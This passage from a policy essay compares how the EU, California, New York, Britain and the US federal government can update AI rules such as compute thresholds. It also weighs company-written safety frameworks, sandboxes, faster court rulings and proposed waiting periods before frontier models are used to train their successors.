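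Replacing compute with another single number would not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. Anthropic wants to combine several tests of finished models with outside evaluation. This approach would track danger more closely than compute does, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply.

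### Who can change the number in the United States?

California's legislators considered letting an agency change the threshold but decided against it. SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. By September 2025, legislators had replaced that power with a yearly report.

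California's Department of Technology must write the report and recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It has to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of capabilities, even though Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for a compute threshold.

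If the department recommended a lower number in January 2027, the legislature could pass it that autumn, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. The EU's delegated act on platform data took about as long. But California's legislature can ignore the recommendation, whereas an EU delegated act takes effect unless somebody stops it.

California may yet give its agencies more power. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies and could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. These powers would go much further than changing a threshold.

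New York's RAISE Act creates a rule-making office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A general power to make rules normally lets an agency add detail, such as the form a report should take, but not replace a number in the statute. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks in restaurants and cinemas. The city's Board of Health had set the limit under broad powers to protect health, and the court held that the board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected lawmakers. The state legislature could avoid a legal challenge on these grounds by expressly allowing the office to change the act's compute threshold.

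If each jurisdiction changes its threshold separately, developers will face more inconsistent rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American states and other countries already disagree on key definitions, and that such disagreements have delayed legislation before.

### Federal limits on delegation

No compute threshold is in force under federal law, though there have been two. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule from the same month also used 10^26, as Kumar and Manning describe, but the department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. An administration can set a threshold quickly without Congress, and the next administration can quickly remove it.

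Congress could authorise an agency to set and update a threshold. Under the nondelegation doctrine, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for failing it since 1935. In June 2025 the Court upheld, 6–3, a law that lets the FCC decide how much telephone companies pay towards subsidised services. A law that told an agency to adjust a compute threshold for stated purposes would very probably pass the same test.

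The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for an agency that relies on an old law. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to reject a plan that would have pushed electricity generation away from coal. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to secure military supplies, so a developer could have argued that the Act did not clearly cover reports on AI training. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have had to defer to the government's reading of the Act.

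Even an agency with clear permission to write a rule may be slow. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, and the fastest took about a year. An agency might change a single number in a rule faster, but any company newly covered by the law could sue.

### Defining human involvement in Britain

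Under the UK's replacement for the GDPR's Article 22, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Secretary of State can make regulations that describe when human involvement is or is not meaningful. For example, the minister could specify that an employee who sees only the software's recommendation, and not the applicant's file, is not meaningfully involved.

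EU courts have still not answered this question, but a British minister could answer part of it within months. In its 2012 proposal for the GDPR, the Commission asked for a related power to specify safeguards for people against automated decisions. Parliament and the Council removed it, along with most of the proposal's other delegated powers.

They had some reason to, because how much a human must do determines who has rights against a machine's decision. A minister could decide that a brief glance at a file counts as enough human involvement. Both houses of the British Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them, and the House of Commons last rejected a government regulation of any kind in 1979. A court can strike down regulations that go beyond the minister's power, but that would be difficult here because Parliament expressly gave ministers the job of defining the term.

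### Weak scrutiny and unused powers

Parliament and the Council seldom block delegated acts, but in 2019 the Council rejected one on how cars exchange safety warnings because the act favoured Wi-Fi-based technology over the newer 5G. The Commission had spent years on the standard, and groups of carmakers and telecoms companies had lobbied for and against it. The veto prevented a rule that might soon have been out of date, but it left the industry without a common standard.

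A more controversial act survived in 2022. It labelled some gas and nuclear power as environmentally sustainable investments, after heavy lobbying by governments and industry. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object, well short of the 353 votes then needed, and 328 voted against. Austria challenged the act in the EU's General Court that October, arguing among other things that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The court dismissed the case almost three years later. The act applied in the meantime, so companies had to rely on a text that the court might have annulled.

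The Commission can also leave a power unused, even when a law sets a deadline. A 2012 law on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect sprays, required the Commission to set criteria by December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The chemical industry lobbied against strict criteria, and the Commission missed the deadline. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The criteria applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline for setting them.

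Article 51(3) sets no deadline for changing the compute threshold, so it would be hard to prove in court that the Commission had waited too long. By contrast, the EU AI Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that limit high-risk duties for some products where other EU laws already protect people equally well.

### Counting to 10^26

A rule based on a number still requires somebody to decide what to count. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the initial stage of training used 90% to 99% of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use large amounts of computation for other methods, such as having one model write training material for another, and laws often do not account for it.

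Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate its training data. A recital in the AI Act includes data generation in the count, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not data generation. The model would exceed California's threshold only if a court read the definition broadly enough to include it.

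In July 2025, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how developers should count operations, which Reuters covered in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A delegated act could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in four months, but the CJEU could still take about 17 months to resolve a dispute over which operations count towards the new threshold.

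## What other designs deal with the difference in speed?

Delegated acts and agency rules speed up changes to a law's text, but officials still have to notice that the text is out of date and agree on a replacement. A legislature can avoid some of that work by leaving the details to the companies it regulates, or by letting them test products before the rules are final. Courts can answer some questions sooner. Governments could also slow AI development, which the heads of several AI companies now support.

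### Safety rules that companies write

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers, those above its compute and revenue thresholds, to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own approach to them. The topics include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft and how it handles risks from using the model internally.

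A framework can therefore change without a vote in the legislature. Suppose a company promises to test every new model with 200 questions about biological weapons, and within a year its models can answer all of them. The company can switch to a harder test, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, and then comply with the revised version. It must also review the framework at least once a year. By comparison, European standards bodies took 41 months to produce their first standard for high-risk AI.

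New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate contains the same duty to write, publish and comply with a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to check whether they can reuse what they already have.

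A company that can update its framework can also weaken it. It must give a reason, but nobody has to approve the change. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which predates the California law, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers adopt such a clause, one such release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. California can seek up to $1 million from a company that violates its own framework, but it has much less power over a company whose framework requires very little.

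Companies can also argue about what their own frameworks mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court might have to interpret such a passage much as it would a statute, but its ruling would cover only one company's document, which the company could then rewrite.

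These duties still improve on voluntary frameworks, because a company can no longer quietly drop a commitment or mislead the public about keeping it. But they may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge some state AI laws, and California's and New York's could be prime targets.

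### Sandboxes and experimental laws

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or adapted. The company can try something new sooner, and the regulator gets evidence before it writes permanent rules. In January 2026, for example, Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work without them.

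Most evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first year. It reported that about 90% of the firms in the first group continued towards a wider launch. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that did not enter. The paper attributes part of the gain to lower regulatory costs and less uncertainty, which supports the idea that unclear law is expensive for small companies. But investors may also treat admission as official approval. These figures don't show whether customers were better off or whether the regulator wrote better rules.

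The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have access to an AI sandbox. Authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. The original deadline for opening the sandboxes was 2 August 2026, the same day that most high-risk duties were due to begin, so few companies could have learned anything from one in time. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the postponed duties begin for systems such as recruitment software. A year-long trial that started on the new deadline would still end after those duties begin. Spain chose 12 systems for an early pilot in 2025 and later published guides based on it, which can help companies that never enter a sandbox.

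Relaxed rules can also become a way around the law. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. Ten years is hard to defend as a trial, and the Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* objects that the bill would allow broad deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation.

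Experimental laws, which expire and come with an evaluation, also have a mixed record. They can give lawmakers better evidence, but lawmakers don't have to follow it. In May 2023 France passed one that allowed software, until March 2025, to scan security camera footage at large events for signs of danger such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. An evaluation committee found that the results varied widely, from fairly good at spotting people in closed areas to poor at spotting abandoned bags. Parliament nevertheless voted to extend the experiment by about two years. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025, but only because lawmakers had attached it to a bill on a different subject.

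### Faster rulings

In 2025 the CJEU's expedited procedure took less than half as long as the average preliminary reference. The Court's President fixes an early hearing date and shortens the time for written arguments. In 2018 a Scottish court asked whether the UK could withdraw its notice to leave the EU without the other members' consent, and the CJEU answered in about ten weeks.

That question was purely legal, and the UK's departure date was only months away. The Court has repeatedly refused requests to expedite cases that relied only on the number of people or the amount of money affected. It would probably also refuse a national court's request that relied on the pace of AI progress. The CJEU could widen its criteria, but each expedited case delays others unless the Court gets more staff.

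American trial judges can let a party appeal a disputed legal question early, if the appeals court agrees to hear it. This happened in the suits against ROSS and GitHub, but each appeal still took more than 18 months.

Congress can shorten the route further. Its April 2024 law on TikTok required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and sent any challenge straight to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, less than nine months after enactment. However, the question was whether the law was constitutional, not what its words meant, and the courts could answer it without a trial. The quick ruling also had little effect on TikTok, because President Trump then delayed enforcement for about a year.

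A court cannot decide fair use so quickly, because it needs evidence about the market. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges should still put more weight on speed when they decide how much longer to let the parties gather facts. He also warns lawmakers that a new law may stay unclear for years if it relies on private suits to establish its basic rules.

### Safe harbours and outside auditors

Wilf-Townsend's recommended alternatives include clear safe harbours. How well these work depends on their wording, as the long dispute over "repeat infringer" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act showed.

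Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that loses customers' data has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks, including one from the US standards agency NIST. When NIST revises its framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The law's requirements can therefore change with security practice without a new vote by legislators, although courts may still have to decide what "reasonably" means.

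A company might do everything an AI law requires and still ignore a danger that nobody foresaw when lawmakers wrote it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that complying with an AI law should not by itself protect a company from liability. In American courts, following industry custom does not by itself protect a company either. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

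If courts can always demand more than a safe harbour requires, though, companies lose the certainty it is meant to provide. The AI Act presumes that systems built to harmonised standards comply with the requirements those standards cover. This is a reasonable compromise, because an authority can still rebut the presumption.

Outside auditors can examine a model soon after training and change their tests for the next one. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR published findings the following month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But an auditor's opinion does not bind a court, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess mortgage securities, and the agencies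 gave top ratings to many that later failed. Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to do the testing. That would reduce the problem if the government also decided who tested each company.

### Could AI make the law move faster?

AI may change the speed of the law without any reform. Thompson (2026) argues in *Hyperlaw* that AI will make litigation cheaper, so fewer disputes will settle and courts will have more chances to revise precedent.

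In this argument, a plaintiff settles for no less than the expected award at trial minus legal costs, and a defendant pays no more than the expected loss plus legal costs. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, and the plaintiff sees a 70% chance of winning while the defendant puts that chance at 50%. If a trial costs each side $15,000, the plaintiff will accept $55,000 and the defendant will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. If AI halves the cost of a trial, the plaintiff wants at least $62,500 and the defendant will pay at most $57,500, so they go to court.

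AI also makes contracts cheaper to write. People could cover more possible problems in advance and have fewer disputes, which would slow legal change. Or they could write shorter contracts, because going to court had become cheaper. Thompson cannot tell which effect will be stronger where contracts are common. The prediction is clearer for accidents and defamation, where the two sides usually have no contract. Thompson suggests that liability law, which took decades to adjust to railways, might adjust to self-driving cars in a decade or less.

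The evidence so far is about lawyers' work, not the courts. Thompson cites experiments in which AI made people 12% to 32% faster at legal tasks and raised law students' productivity by up to 130%. In a 2026 survey of 27 countries, 40% of lawyers worked in offices that used AI, up from 22% a year earlier. None of this shows that fewer cases settle. Thompson acknowledges that overwhelmed courts could respond by raising fees or making it harder to sue.

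Also, more lawsuits do not necessarily produce more binding answers, because appeals courts and the Supreme Court can decide only so many cases. The many copyright suits against AI companies, for example, have not settled whether training is fair use. More rulings by lower courts could even lead to more circuit splits. Cheaper lawyers would probably not have prevented the settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, since the possible damages were far larger than any legal bill.

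Faster change would also make the law harder to predict, and Thompson warns that investors may hold back if they don't know which rules will govern their returns. If courts revised a doctrine every two years, it would never settle, even if each case ended quickly.

### Slowing AI

Governments could also reduce the difference in speed by slowing AI development. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee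 Open Letter*, says every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The US government could already delay some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a developer that holds back a release may still use the model internally to help build the next one.

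*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, opposes a general pause and proposes principles for a federal law. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait for its own models.

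Two analyses estimate that the wait would delay AI progress by a few months. Both use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. He supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement.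 Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses Anthropic's 14 days as far too short.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that the plan would slow the wrong companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he calls it "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. He adds that it would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. The objection about costs is a serious one against mandatory audits and risk assessments, which could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. It is weaker against the wait, which would apply only to frontier models and burden their developers the most.

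In September, Sacks replied that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Amodei recommends at least 60 days, but Anthropic chose 14, which suggests that competition limits how far a company will go on its own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

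Even the longest wait that Amodei suggests as a starting point is short beside the delays in court.

| Delay | Length | Number of 90-day waits that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average CJEU reference in 2025 | 16.9 months | About 6 |
| SCHUFA reference | 26 months | About 9 |
| ROSS, from suit to appeals ruling | 6 years 4 months | About 26 |
| Computer crime law, from the split in Nosal to Van Buren | 9 years | About 37 |

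At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizons of leading AI models grow about 26-fold during an average CJEU reference. For them only to double in that time, AI progress would have to slow by a factor of nearly five. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate is roughly the minimum time needed to change the AI Act's compute threshold. It would help an authority that needs to finish guidelines but would do little for a court. Amodei's aim, however, is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can control it, and a delay could help with that even if no court ruled any sooner.

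The wait would also need a law, but eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Any such law would raise questions about what it covers. Lifland quotes Amodei as wanting to restrict models with "significantly greater capabilities" and noting that developers have for years used AI for routine work such as writing code to filter training data. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a new model could do that work during the wait. If they left the question to the courts, a single 90-day wait would almost certainly end before the first ruling.
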